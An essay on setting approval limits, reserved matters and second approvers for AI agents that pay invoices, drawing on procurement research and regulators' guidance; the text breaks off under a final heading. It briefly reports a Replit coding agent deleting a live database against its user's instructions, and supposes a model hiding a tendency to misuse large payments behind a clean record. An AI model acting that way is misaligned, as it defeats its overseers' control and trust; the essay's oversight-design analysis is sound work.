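If the agent's limit is $1,000, people have to approve 600 invoices a month, and 8.6% of the money goes out without anyone seeing the invoice. With a $10,000 limit, people approve 150 invoices and 29.3% goes out unseen. With a $50,000 limit, they approve 20 and 69.3% goes out unseen.

Compared with requiring approval for everything, the $1,000 limit saves 1,400 approvals, and each one saved lets an average of $400 through unchecked. Raising the limit to $10,000 saves another 450 approvals and lets through an average of $3,000 for each. Raising it again to $50,000 is a much worse tradeoff, because it saves only 130 more approvals and lets through an average of $20,000 for each.

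Whether an approval is worth its cost depends on how often it prevents a loss. Let *p* be the chance that the agent would wrongly pay an invoice, *q* the chance that the approver notices the mistake, and *s* the share of the amount that the firm would lose if nobody did. Reviewing an invoice for amount *v* then saves *p* × *q* × *s* × *v* on average. If a review costs *c*, it pays for itself when the amount exceeds

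*v\** = *c* / (*p* × *q* × *s*).

Suppose a review takes ten minutes of a manager's time at $90 an hour, so *c* is $15, and the manager notices half of the mistakes.

| Invoices the agent gets wrong | Share of the amount lost | Break-even amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | All | $600 |
| 1 in 100 | All | $3,000 |
| 1 in 100 | One fifth | $15,000 |
| 1 in 500 | All | $15,000 |

With one mistake in 100 and no money recovered, a $1,000 limit and a $10,000 limit have the same expected total cost. The lower limit requires 450 more reviews, which cost $6,750 and catch an average of 2.25 bad invoices, worth $6,750 in total.

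The range in the table is so wide that the same firm could defend a limit of $600 or $15,000, and before the agent starts work, the firm doesn't know how often the agent will be wrong. Tests on old invoices give a rough estimate, but they may not include new kinds of fraud. The firm can get a more reliable figure by starting with a low limit and counting the mistakes its approvers find. Approvers miss some mistakes, particularly if they have 600 invoices to read, so the true error rate will be higher than the one calculated from their count.

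The formula relies on averages, which work for a firm that can absorb a $10,000 loss but can mislead one that can't. It also assumes that mistakes are equally common at every amount, although a fraudster who learns of a $10,000 limit will send an invoice for $9,900.

For an AI agent, however, the larger problem is that mistakes come in groups. A clerk may mishandle one invoice in a hundred, usually a different sort each time. An agent that mistakes one supplier's payment reminder for a new invoice will probably do the same with every reminder in that format, and so will every other instance of the same model. Under a $10,000 limit, the agent pays 1,850 invoices worth $1.91 million each month without review. If it wrongly pays a scattered 1% of them, the firm loses about $19,100, but if a single flaw affects a tenth of them, the firm loses about $191,000 and may not find out until suppliers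 send refunds, if they ever do.

The 29.3% figure also describes an ordinary month. Someone who takes control of the agent can invent invoices, so the firm's past invoices don't show how much damage is possible. If the agent made 1,850 payments of $9,999 each, it would send out $18.5 million without breaking its limit. A person could do this too, but would need weeks of typing and would probably attract attention. An agent therefore needs both a limit on each approval and a cumulative limit on the total that all of its instances can approve over a period.

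The firm can improve on both options by also considering whether an invoice matches an order and a delivery record. The agent could pay up to $10,000 on an invoice that matches and up to $1,000 on one that doesn't. Upper Iowa University already makes this distinction for its human signatories. An ordinary program, rather than the agent, should compare the documents, because an agent that has misread an invoice may also misjudge whether it matches.

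### What tight limits cost

When money goes missing, managers tend to lower signing limits. The best experimental evidence suggests that this can make purchases more expensive. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021), by the economists Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat, reports a field experiment with the government of Punjab, Pakistan. The experiment involved 600 procurement officers in 26 districts, who bought everyday goods such as paper for government offices. An officer normally couldn't pay a supplier until the accountant general's office had approved the documents, and that office could ask for more documents or delay the approval.

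The economists randomly assigned the officers to four groups. The first carried on as before. Officers in the second got more autonomy. They had 100,000 rupees (then about $1,000) to spend without advance approval, and the accountants could demand only the documents on a fixed list. Officers in the third could earn bonuses for buying well, and those in the fourth got both the autonomy and the chance to earn bonuses.

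Autonomy alone reduced prices by about 9% without reducing quality. The effect was stronger where the supervising accountants tended to hold approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses did little overall and helped only where the accountants did not cause delays. One plausible explanation is that suppliers charge more when they may have to wait months for payment, and officers can do little about this unless they have cash to pay sooner.

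In *Autonomy*, a VoxDev summary of the study, the economists write that the advance checks bureaucrats face are in many places "probably doing more harm than good". They suggest giving bureaucrats more autonomy and rigorously auditing purchases afterwards. They also say that autonomy could, over time, attract dishonest people to the job.

*Discretion and Public Procurement Outcomes* (Hoekman and Tas, 2022) is a much broader study that points in the same direction, though its evidence is weaker. It compared contract awards in 33 countries, using the European Union's database of public tenders. The amount of discretion the law gave officials had no association with average costs, but contract prices were higher where authorities restricted discretion more in practice. The causation could run the other way, because a government that keeps overpaying may tighten its practice in response. Still,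 the difference between law and practice fits the Punjab result, where the benefit of autonomy depended heavily on the accountants' habits.

The invoice firm can estimate the cost of waiting for approval. Suppose suppliers of a quarter of its invoices by value offer a 2% discount for payment within ten days, and any invoice needing approval misses the deadline. With a $1,000 limit, invoices worth $5.95 million wait for approval each month, and the firm loses $29,750 in discounts, over three times the $9,000 it spends on reviews. Raising the limit to $10,000 would recover only $6,750 of the discounts, because most of the money is in large invoices that would still wait. The firm would gain more by getting its approvers to answer within a week.

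Other studies have found that discretion raises prices. Szucs (2024), in *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, examined a Hungarian reform that let public buyers avoid an open auction for contracts below a certain value. Discretion led to higher prices and less productive contractors, and it benefited firms connected to the central government's party. Many buyers kept contract values just below the threshold to avoid auctions. According to Szucs's model of their choices, buyers would give up more contract value to gain discretion in markets with more connected firms, which suggests favoritism more than a wish to avoid paperwork.

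The Czech Republic changed its thresholds in 2012 and 2016, and Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus (2025) used the changes to study construction contracts. They found contracts clustered just below the thresholds. When the reforms limited discretion, final prices fell.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the governments loosened different controls. Punjab gave officers some freedom from an approver who caused delays, and they were buying goods whose prices anyone can compare. In Hungary, buyers no longer had to hold an auction. An auction lowers the price by making suppliers compete, even if the officials are inattentive, while an approval lowers it only if the approver notices a problem and objects. A company can therefore raise a buyer's signing limit and still require three quotes for anything above $5,000, much as the federal government bases its competition requirements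 on the purchase amount.

The case against slow approvals applies to AI agents as much as to officers in Punjab, because delay does the same harm whoever is waiting. The 9% saving probably doesn't transfer to an agent that only pays invoices, because someone else has already agreed the price, but it could apply to an agent that also negotiates.

An AI agent lacks the usual motives for favoritism, such as family or party ties, but it may have other biases that suppliers can exploit. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft study of a simulated market, found that shopping agents strongly favored the first offer they received. Replying quickly gave sellers an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did. Newer models may be harder to sway, but a supplier can test tricks on an agent repeatedly at almost no cost, and a trick that works on one laboratory's agent will probably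 work on the other thirty-nine. An agent that chooses suppliers should therefore have a lower limit than one that pays for orders people have placed, or should have to collect competing quotes.

### Matters reserved at any amount

An amount is a useful limit only when it roughly measures the possible harm, and the British government has long recognized that it sometimes doesn't. Under *Managing Public Money*, the UK Treasury's handbook for public spending, each department may spend up to certain limits without asking the Treasury. But spending that is novel, contentious or repercussive needs the Treasury's consent even when the sum is well within those limits.

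English academy trusts, the charities that run many state schools, follow a similar rule, and their *Academy Trust Handbook* defines the three words. A transaction is novel if the trust has no experience of it or it falls outside the trust's normal business. It is contentious if it might bring criticism from Parliament, the public or the media. It is repercussive if it is likely to pressure other trusts to do the same.

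Each word covers a risk that the price doesn't reflect. If a department pays £5,000 to a person who suffered from an official mistake, and 40,000 others suffered from the same mistake, it has more or less committed the government to paying £200 million. With novel spending, nobody has enough experience to know what could go wrong. Contentious spending can cause damage through press coverage even when the amount is small, for example when a minister approves a £900 chair.

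A schedule for people can keep its list of reserved matters short because other safeguards protect the organization. A buyer with a $10,000 limit usually can't open the payroll system, and one who could would know that deleting it was not part of the job. AI agents often have broader access than any one task requires, because it is easier to connect an agent to a whole system than to the few functions it needs. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warn in guidance on agentic AI that anyone who takes over such an agent also gains its "excessive privileges", according to ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments*.

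Many of the most harmful things an agent can do with this access have no useful price, so a spending limit doesn't catch them.

| Act | Amount involved | Possible result | What the agent could still do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting records | None | Loss of the evidence for past payments | Delete its own drafts, if someone can restore them |
| Changing a supplier's bank details | None | Every later payment goes to a thief | Flag the request and hold payments |
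| Granting access | None | Someone else gains the power to pay | Nothing |
| Accepting contract terms | Often small, sometimes nothing | Liability, automatic renewal or loss of rights over data | Accept terms that the company's lawyers have approved word for word |

Changing a supplier's bank details is the clearest example of something an invoice-paying agent should not do without approval, whatever the amount. Suppose a supplier bills the firm $8,000 a month, and an email that appears to come from the supplier announces a new account. Changing the account number involves no payment, so the agent's $10,000 limit doesn't apply to it. The next payment is within the limit and matches a real order and a real delivery, so it will pass every control based on the amount or the documents. People also fall for this trick, which is one form of what the FBI calls business email compromise, for which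 victims reported losses of about $2.8 billion in 2024. Firms that take the fraud seriously have an employee phone the supplier, using a number they already had, before anyone changes the account, and an agent should have to wait for that call too.

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, although he had told it to make no changes without permission. He was able to restore the data. The harm from a deletion depends mostly on whether a copy exists, so a firm can give its agent more freedom to delete data if it keeps backups that the agent can't reach.

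Granting access is more dangerous than it looks because it can undo the rest of the schedule. An agent with a $10,000 limit that can give another account the power to pay $50,000 doesn't really have a $10,000 limit. The same goes for an agent that can edit its own limit, its instructions or the log of its actions. In COSO's example, the reserved matter is a change of this kind, to the agent's confidence threshold.

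A contract's price can be a misleading guide to its risk. A free trial may turn into a three-year subscription. A $50-a-month service may come with a clause that makes the firm pay the provider's legal costs without limit, or one that lets the provider keep the firm's customer data. Employees click through such terms too, but they sign up for new services only now and then, while an agent that looks for tools to finish its tasks might do so every day.

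The Treasury's three words are harder than a list of acts to apply to an agent. Ordinary software can detect and block a change of bank details without relying on the agent's judgment. Whether a payment is contentious, though, depends on politics, recent news and the mood of the staff. A language model can often make a decent guess, but a company would be unwise to let the agent alone decide whether its own decision needs approval.

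Novelty is easier because a program can check much of it, such as whether a payment is the first to a supplier, to a country or in a currency. If the invoice firm sees 60 new suppliers a month, requiring a person to approve the first payment to each would add at most 60 reviews and $900 in monthly costs. Some of those payments would need approval anyway because of their size.

Repercussive decisions may deserve even more attention with agents than in government. When a clerk waives a $30 late fee for a customer with a sad story, the decision usually affects only that customer. An agent that waives the fee has in effect made a policy, because every instance of the agent will probably do the same for anyone who tells a similar story, and customers can share the wording online. A firm with 20,000 late payers could lose $600,000 a month through $30 waivers. Exceptions to a company's normal terms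 should therefore be reserved matters for an agent, even when a clerk could make them freely.

All of this adds to the approvers' work, so the list shouldn't include every act that could go wrong. Acts that are easy to reverse, such as saving a draft order or moving a file to a folder, can stay off it. A reasonable test is whether the firm could restore the earlier position within a day at little cost. A changed account number meets that test only until the first payment goes out, so the agent has to hold payments as soon as it flags the request.

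### What regulators advise

Financial regulators have endorsed limits both by amount and by kind of act, but have left firms to set the amounts. The FSB's June 2026 draft proposed a value threshold, especially for transactions with customers' money, above which an agent would need either human approval or dual authorization, meaning the agreement of two parties. The FSB also suggested keeping agents from using payment systems directly, so that a person has to carry out the payment. It proposed defining which actions an agent may never take and which need human approval, such as high-risk actions and steps outside the scope that people first gave the agent.

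If a firm followed the suggestion about payment systems exactly, a value threshold would add little, because a person would already handle every payment. The FSB offered these controls as examples of what some institutions do, so a firm can choose among them. For example, it could keep a new agent away from the payment system at first and introduce a value threshold later.

The final guidance of October 2026 is stricter in tone. It includes risk-based triggers for human approval and, Reuters reports, calls for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses. Neither Reuters nor DIGIT reports whether the FSB kept the value threshold. A bank that adopted one after the June draft has no obvious reason to drop it, since an amount can serve as a risk-based trigger. But the bank would have reason to add other triggers, because a value threshold alone would miss the changed bank details.

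Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also distinguishes among kinds of act. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the regulator worries most about agents that go beyond giving information and start to make transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or invest "at speed and scale". Borrowing is a good example of a matter to reserve for approval whatever the amount, because a spending limit may not cover a loan, which brings money in but which the firm still has to repay.

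The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a voluntary framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the most detailed advice on where to require human approval. It recommends checkpoints for high-stakes actions, including editing sensitive data and anything that may create legal liability, and for irreversible ones, including permanently deleting data and making payments. It also suggests a checkpoint for unusual behavior, such as a delivery agent choosing a route twice as long as the median. Users could be allowed to add their own limits, it suggests, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount.

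If the entry on payments means that a person must approve every payment because it is irreversible, the invoice firm is back to 2,000 approvals a month. The IMDA probably doesn't intend this for a $40 invoice, and some payments are easier to reverse than others. A firm can often recover an overpayment to a supplier it has used for ten years by deducting it from the next invoice, while money sent to a thief's account is usually gone within hours. The firm could reasonably let its agent pay established suppliers up to the limit and require approval for payments to anyone else.

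The checkpoint for unusual behavior catches actions that spending limits and lists of reserved acts can both miss. Suppose a cleaning company has billed the firm about $300 a month for years and then sends an invoice for $9,000. The amount is under $10,000, the supplier is well known and the bank account hasn't changed. A rule requiring a person to review any invoice over three times the supplier's usual amount would stop it.

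## Raising a limit: seniority for people, track record for agents

An organization that starts an AI agent on a low limit will eventually want to raise it. Organizations mostly raise a person's limit by promoting them. At Surrey, an ordinary Executive Board member may approve purchases of up to £500,000 and the Chief Operating Officer up to £5 million, and those limits stay the same when someone new takes the job. An agent has no rank, so the obvious substitute is its track record. Whether that is a good substitute depends on why organizations trust rank.

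### Why limits rise with rank

Senior people see more of the organization. A head of department knows the department needs a microscope, while the Chief Operating Officer may also know the department next door bought one last year and hardly uses it.

Promotion also filters out careless people. Suppose one new buyer in ten is careless, and each annual review removes half of the careless buyers who remain. After four reviews, fewer than one in a hundred of those left are careless, although nobody has become more careful. People who have been promoted also usually have more to lose in salary, pension and reputation.

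Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain more exactly when a boss should delegate a decision. They separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a boss and a subordinate look for a good project. The boss has probability *E* of learning which project suits her best, and the subordinate has probability *e* of learning which suits him best. If the boss knows, she picks her favorite, which is worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate knows, he proposes his favorite and she approves it, because a project picked blindly might be far worse. His favorite is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* is at most 1 and measures how closely their interests align.

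Leaving aside the cost of her own effort, the boss can expect

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

if she keeps formal authority, and

*eαB* + (1 − *e*)*EB*

if she hands it over. For given values of *E* and *e*, the difference is *Ee*(1 − *α*)*B*. So she gives up little when the stakes are small, when the subordinate wants what she wants, or when she wouldn't have known better anyway. In return, the subordinate works harder to find a good project, since she can no longer overrule him.

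The model has only two people and no career ladder, but it fits signing limits rather well. Junior staff get decisions with a small *B*. Promotion selects people with a higher *α*, and Aghion and Tirole mention recruitment, training and career design as ways to raise *α*.

Much less of this applies to an AI agent. Wider information carries over best, since a company can connect its agent to every department's purchasing records. Promotion can't serve as a filter among copies of a model, because they run the same software, though a company can choose between models. An agent also has no pension to protect. There is little reason to think it will read an invoice more carefully because nobody can overrule it, so the company loses one of the main benefits of delegating. Delegation still saves approvers' time and reduces delay.

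An organization may already be making that saving unofficially. Aghion and Tirole point out that an overloaded boss loses real authority and ends up approving poor projects. If a manager has 600 invoices to approve and no time to look at them, *E* is close to zero, and the agent's limit is in effect higher than the one in the schedule.

For *Capital allocation and delegation of decision-making authority within firms*, Graham, Harvey and Puri (2015) surveyed over 1,000 American chief executives in 2006. Nearly half (46.5%) said they decided on acquisitions alone or almost alone. They shared investment decisions most, where they depend on knowledge from people below them. Chief executives who had been in the job longer or had a background in finance delegated less, as the model predicts for a boss who is already well informed. When dividing money among divisions, many considered a manager's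 reputation for delivering earlier projects, and some relied on "gut feel".

Only 11% of the chief executives answered the survey, and they were describing their own behavior. It covers what they share with other top managers and has no data on approval limits. Still, it suggests that firms give more money to people who have done well with it before. A company that let an agent earn a higher limit would be copying that practice.

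### Limits that belong to a person

Most schedules attach a limit to a job, but two older systems attach it to a named individual. These systems are the closest human precedent for a limit that an agent earns.

In the US government, a contracting officer's authority to sign contracts comes from a written certificate, usually called a warrant, that states its limits. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, has long required the appointing official to consider the size and complexity of the contracts along with the candidate's experience, training, education, judgment, character and reputation. To sign Defense Department contracts above the simplified acquisition threshold, an officer normally also needs two years of contracting experience, the required courses and a college degree under federal law. The regulation also requires agencies to make the limits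 of an officer's authority readily available to the public. Suppliers generally can't hold the federal government to a contract just because the officer seemed to have authority, so they have good reason to check those limits.

Banks give each loan officer an individual lending authority, which is the largest loan the officer may approve alone. Under the Federal Reserve's *Commercial Bank Examination Manual*, a bank's lending policy should set limits for all lending officers, and these may be somewhat higher for experience and tenure if the bank has clear policies and enforces them. Judging an officer's record is harder in lending than in purchasing, because loans go bad slowly. An officer who started lending in a boom may have no defaults for four years and many in the fifth. A sensible credit department therefore also reads a sample of the officer's files to see whether the loans looked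 sound when they were approved.

In both systems, a long record without mistakes is not enough to raise a limit. A contracting officer who has placed 3,000 orders for printer paper has shown reliability, but the appointing official would still want to know whether the officer has ever negotiated a building contract.

### What 3,000 clean invoices prove

The tempting translation for an agent is to raise its limit after a long enough run of clean work. Suppose the agent gets each invoice wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* correct invoices in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest error rate that a clean run leaves plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, is the *p* that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

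*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A run of 3,000 invoices without an error puts the error rate below about 0.1%. The invoice firm in the previous section gets 1,400 invoices a month under $1,000, so its agent could complete such a run on small invoices in a little over two months. The firm gets only 20 a month above $50,000, so the same run on those would take twelve and a half years.

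Large invoices also need stronger proof, because each mistake costs more. Under the break-even formula, a review costs more than it saves once the agent's error rate falls below *c* / (*q* × *s* × *v*). The table assumes, as before, that a review costs $15 and catches half of the mistakes, and that the firm never recovers a wrong payment.

| Invoice size | Average | Invoices a month | Error rate below which review stops paying | Clean invoices needed to show it | Time needed |
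|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $400 | 1,400 | 7.5% | 40 | Under a day |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $3,000 | 450 | 1% | 300 | 3 weeks |
| $10,000 to $50,000 | $20,000 | 130 | 0.15% | 2,000 | 15 months |
| Over $50,000 | $100,000 | 20 | 0.03% | 10,000 | 42 years |

On these figures, the firm could justify a $10,000 limit within a month and a $50,000 limit after more than a year, but it could never justify a higher limit from the agent's record alone. If the firm usually recovered four fifths of a wrong payment, the longest wait would fall to about eight years, which is still longer than any current model is likely to stay in service.

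The table optimistically assumes that the firm knows which invoices were clean. If the firm relies on approvers who notice half of the mistakes, it needs twice as many apparently clean invoices to establish the same bound, so every wait doubles. The rule of three also assumes that each invoice is an independent test. If the agent's mistakes depend on how a supplier lays out its invoices, and the 3,000 invoices come from 200 suppliers, the firm has run something closer to 200 tests, which gives a bound of 1.5%.

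The rule is also too strict in one way. An agent that averages one mistake per 5,000 invoices has only a 55% chance of processing 3,000 without one. A firm that restarts the count after every mistake will keep good agents at low limits, and may also teach its staff not to report small errors. Allowing one mistake raises the number of invoices needed for the 0.1% bound from 3,000 to about 4,700, which seems reasonable.

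### Why the record on small invoices doesn't cover large ones

The agent's record on $600 invoices is some evidence of how well it would handle a $60,000 invoice for one delivery at an agreed price, because both invoices have the same parts. But large invoices often involve staged payments and deductions, and the agent's 3,000 cases may have included neither, so its error rate on staged invoices could be high even if its error rate on simple ones is low.

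Fraud makes the problem worse. If one small invoice in 5,000 is fraudulent, there is a better than even chance that a batch of 3,000 small invoices contains no fraud, so the agent can have a perfect record without ever having handled a fraudulent invoice.

If a limit rises automatically, a thief can predict when it will go up and wait. Credit card companies call a version of this bust-out fraud, in which a customer repays small balances on time until the limit goes up, then borrows the maximum and disappears. A fake supplier could similarly send an agent plausible $300 invoices for six months and then one for $45,000.

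The agent might also behave differently when more is at stake. An embezzler can handle petty cash honestly for years. A model with an undetected tendency to misuse large payments would build up the same record on small invoices as a model without it, so the record can't distinguish them. A longer record on small invoices won't show how common such models are, either.

The firm doesn't have to wait twelve years, because it can test an agent in ways that no employee would accept. Five years of archives would hold about 1,200 invoices above $50,000. The firm can run them all through the agent in an afternoon without actually paying them, and if the agent handles every one correctly, the bound is 0.25%. This is still well above the 0.03% in the table, and it is a bound on ordinary mistakes, since the archive contains only the frauds that somebody noticed. To test for other frauds, the firm can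 plant altered invoices, such as one with a changed digit or a second bill for the same delivery.

Pooling results from many firms also helps to build a track record faster, although all the instances of a model share its faults. A software supplier whose agent serves 200 similar firms would have data on about 4,000 large invoices a month and could collect 3,000 in roughly three weeks. Each firm would then have to judge how closely its own invoices and software resemble those of the other firms.

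### Uneven ability

Promotion rests on the assumption that someone who is good at one job will be decent at the next, which is unreliable even for people. Benson, Li and Shue, in *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (2019), found that firms tended to promote their best salespeople, and that better salespeople made worse managers.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents completed research tasks without human help. Between August 1 and October 18, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing code for running and serving models. A manager who trusted them to write that code because of their monitoring record would have seen three in four attempts fail. The agents also succeeded less often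 on longer tasks. In October they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight.

Monitoring is probably easier for people too, so the gap doesn't prove that agents are more uneven than employees. *Humanity’s First Exam*, a Google paper (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), offers better evidence. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. A person who can answer such a question once can usually do it again, but when a model had to be right on every repeat and every close variant of a question, the average for those five fell to 85.8%.

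The researchers built the exam from questions that at least one model on their panel had already failed, so these scores exaggerate how often models fail at easy things. They also tested single questions and answers, without the tools an agent would have. The drop between the two scores matters most for a signing limit, because an invoice agent deals with the same suppliers every month, and a firm that has watched it read one invoice correctly wants to know whether it will read the next eleven correctly.

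Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. So an agent that has made no mistakes on electronic invoices might do badly with photographs of delivery notes. The invoice firm would do better to set limits separately for each kind of work, for example by raising the limit to $10,000 for electronic invoices that match an order and keeping it at $1,000 for scanned ones.

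### When the model changes

Unlike a promoted buyer, who is still the same person, an agent may not be the software that built the track record, because developers replace their models every few months, often under a similar name. The firm is then applying a limit to one version based on the record of another.

There is a decent case for letting the new version inherit the limit. Newer models are usually better, and progress has been fast. EconoTimes reports that the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46%, although OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned. If every new version started from zero, an agent would never complete the fifteen-month wait for invoices of $10,000 to $50,000.

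But a new version of a model can be better on average and still make new mistakes. Suppose the old version always recognized one supplier's payment reminders and the new one treats them as invoices. The firm won't find this in the developer's benchmark scores. A reasonable compromise is to let the new version keep the old version's limit if it passes a retest on the firm's own cases.

The firm can replay 3,000 recent invoices through the new version, without paying any, and compare its decisions with the old version's. If the two agree every time, the rule of three puts their rate of disagreement below 0.1%. The new version can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where they disagree, so its error rate is at most the old rate plus 0.1 percentage points. More likely, they will disagree on a few dozen invoices, and an employee can check 30 of those in about five hours. If the new version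 is right on 25 and wrong on five, it is the better version overall, but the firm should still find out what the five have in common before it gives the new version the old one's limit.

A set of recent invoices will contain few rare cases, so the firm should add old mistakes, known frauds, planted errors and as many large invoices as it can find. Replaying past cases works well for an agent that approves or rejects, but badly for one that negotiates, because the supplier's replies would have changed with the agent's offers. A month or two at a lower limit is a better test for an agent that negotiates.

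New instructions, a new tool or access to another database can change what the agent does as much as a new model can. The firm also needs advance notice from its software supplier and enough time on the old version to run the comparison. Without both, the cautious choice is to return the agent to its starting limit whenever the model changes.

### Stages and expiry dates

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook produced with the consultancy Capgemini, builds staged authority into a written authorization for each agent. At the end of each phase (design, deployment and monitoring), the authorization has to meet set criteria and get the required approvals. The authorization records what evidence would justify giving the agent more authority, how often people will review it, and which events require a fresh authorization. An organization that uses one agent in two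 workflows writes two authorizations, whereas a federal warrant goes with the officer from one purchase to the next.

The World Economic Forum's playbook recommends starting with work where errors do little harm and can be reversed, and where everyone agrees on what a correct result looks like. It lets each organization set its own thresholds for promotion, so one company could require 300 invoices processed without error and another could require 10,000.

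Hospitals have a longer history of granting authority task by task. Under a scheme that the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate introduced in 2005, supervisors decide separately for each activity how much supervision a trainee needs, from only watching to working alone. A trainee surgeon may close wounds unsupervised but still need a senior surgeon in the room for an appendectomy. Supervisors base each decision on repeated observation of that activity, so skill at stitching doesn't count toward the appendectomy. For agents whose ability varies from task to task, this works better than granting authority by rank.

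In aviation, a track record also expires. Under American rules, a pilot who wants to carry passengers, however experienced, must have made three takeoffs and three landings in the same category and class of aircraft within the preceding 90 days.

| Scheme | Who or what holds the authority | Evidence for granting or raising it | What ends or reopens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal contracting warrant | A named officer | Experience, training and judgment, weighed against the contracts' size and complexity | Reassignment, departure or poor performance |
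| Bank lending authority | A named loan officer | Experience, tenure and the quality of past loans | The bank's own reviews |
| Medical training | A trainee, for one activity | Supervisors' observations of that activity | The supervisors' judgment |
| Carrying passengers | A pilot, for one class of aircraft | Three recent takeoffs and landings | 90 days without them |
| World Economic Forum | An agent, in one workflow | Thresholds that the organization sets according to risk | A scheduled review or a listed event |

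An expiry date on an AI agent's limit is a useful backup to a list of events that trigger a review. A rule that requires a review after a model update works only if someone notices the update, but the limit expires either way. If nobody renews it, the agent can keep preparing payments while a person approves each one. Suppliers still get paid, and the extra work of approving payments is enough to get the accountable owner's attention.

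The period between renewals should be long enough to produce enough evidence to decide whether to renew the limit. In six months, the invoice firm gets 2,700 invoices between $1,000 and $10,000. If the agent handles all of them correctly, its error rate is below about 0.11%, and the owner can renew the limit with some confidence. The firm gets only 120 invoices above $50,000 in that time, so even if the agent makes no mistakes on them, its error rate could plausibly be 2.5%. The firm could renew that limit based on replayed and planted invoices, or it could keep a person approving the 20 a month, which would take less than three and a half hours a month at ten minutes each.

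## Requiring a second approver

The person who approves the invoice firm's 20 largest invoices each month will also miss a mistake now and then. For expensive decisions, many schedules therefore require a second approver, a separate person or system that must approve the decision before it takes effect. Banks often call this the four-eyes rule.

A second approver takes time and will sometimes refuse a good invoice, but gives the firm another chance to catch a bad one. The second check helps much less if both approvers tend to miss the same mistakes.

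### Maker-checker, dual signature and committee

Under maker-checker, one person (the maker) prepares a transaction and another (the checker) reviews and releases it. *Why Dual Approval Matters* (Kayhan, 2024), an article for Citi's business customers, lists payment scams, stolen passwords, processing errors and theft by staff as risks that this reduces. The checker mostly compares details, such as whether the account number matches the one on file. This form suits a large volume of routine payments.

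A dual signature requires two people with similar authority to approve the same finished document, as Partnership Learning does for its larger payments. Like separation of duties, it forces a dishonest employee to find an accomplice. It also helps against outsiders. Roberts argues in *To stop scammers, banks should offer dual approval of transactions* that scammers isolate a person and create urgency, which is much harder to do to two people.

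Members of a committee hear the case together, debate it and decide. Universities and companies use committees for questions that no document answers, such as whether to put up a new building, and that one person's enthusiasm could otherwise decide. Committees are bad at catching a wrong digit, because each member can assume that another has checked the figures.

Kayhan advises naming at least three possible checkers, so payments don't stop when one is on holiday. The software should pick the checker, because a maker who can choose will soon learn which checker reads least carefully.

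### What a second approval adds and costs

An approver can err by accepting something bad or refusing something good. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) analyzes how combining several fallible reviewers affects each error. In its hierarchy, a proposal moves up a chain and needs approval at every level. In a polyarchy, one approval from anyone is enough. A committee accepts a proposal once a set number of members agree.

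Each additional approval an organization requires makes it less likely to accept a bad proposal but more likely to refuse a good one. If two reviewers each independently refuse 5% of good invoices, the probability that both approve a good invoice is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. Together they refuse 9.75% of good invoices, almost twice as many as one reviewer alone.

Suppose 20 of the firm's next 1,000 invoices are wrong. Each reviewer misses 20% of the wrong ones and refuses 5% of the good ones.

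| Rule | Wrong invoices paid, of 20 | Good invoices refused, of 980 | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 4.0 | 49 | 1,000 |
| Both of two, one after the other | 0.8 | 96 | 1,935 |
| Either of two | 7.2 | 2 | 1,065 |
| Two of three, all reading everything | 2.1 | 7 | 3,000 |

Requiring both approvals stops 3.2 more wrong payments than one reviewer does, but it also holds up 47 more good invoices. The committee of three stops more wrong payments and holds up fewer good invoices than the single reviewer, but needs three times the work. A firm can end up with the "either of two" rule by accident if a clerk can take a refused invoice to another manager.

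A chain of two reviewers accepts exactly the same invoices as a committee of two that has to be unanimous. Sah and Stiglitz point out that the chain requires fewer reviews, because the second reviewer never sees what the first has refused. With invoices this saves only 65 reviews in 2,000, since nearly all invoices pass the first review. A research funder that turns down 80% of applications at first reading would save 40% of its reviews.

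The firm can now estimate when a second approver is worth paying for. Suppose a review costs $15, as before, and each good invoice wrongly refused costs $30 in phone calls and delay. Per 1,000 invoices, the first reviewer costs $16,470 and stops 16 wrong payments, so the review pays for itself if the average invoice is more than about $1,030. The second reviewer costs about $15,400 and stops 3.2 more wrong payments, so the average invoice must be more than about $4,800. On these figures, the threshold for requiring a second approver should be between four and five times the threshold for requiring a first.

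In Sah and Stiglitz's model, a stricter approval rule works better when more of the proposals are bad. If invoices from new suppliers are wrong three times as often as those from old ones, the firm has good reason to require a second approver at a lower amount for new suppliers' invoices.

Sah and Stiglitz assume that a reviewer is as careful in a chain as alone. This seems optimistic, since a manager may check less closely if she knows the finance director will check next. They also assume that the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated.

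### When both miss the same mistake

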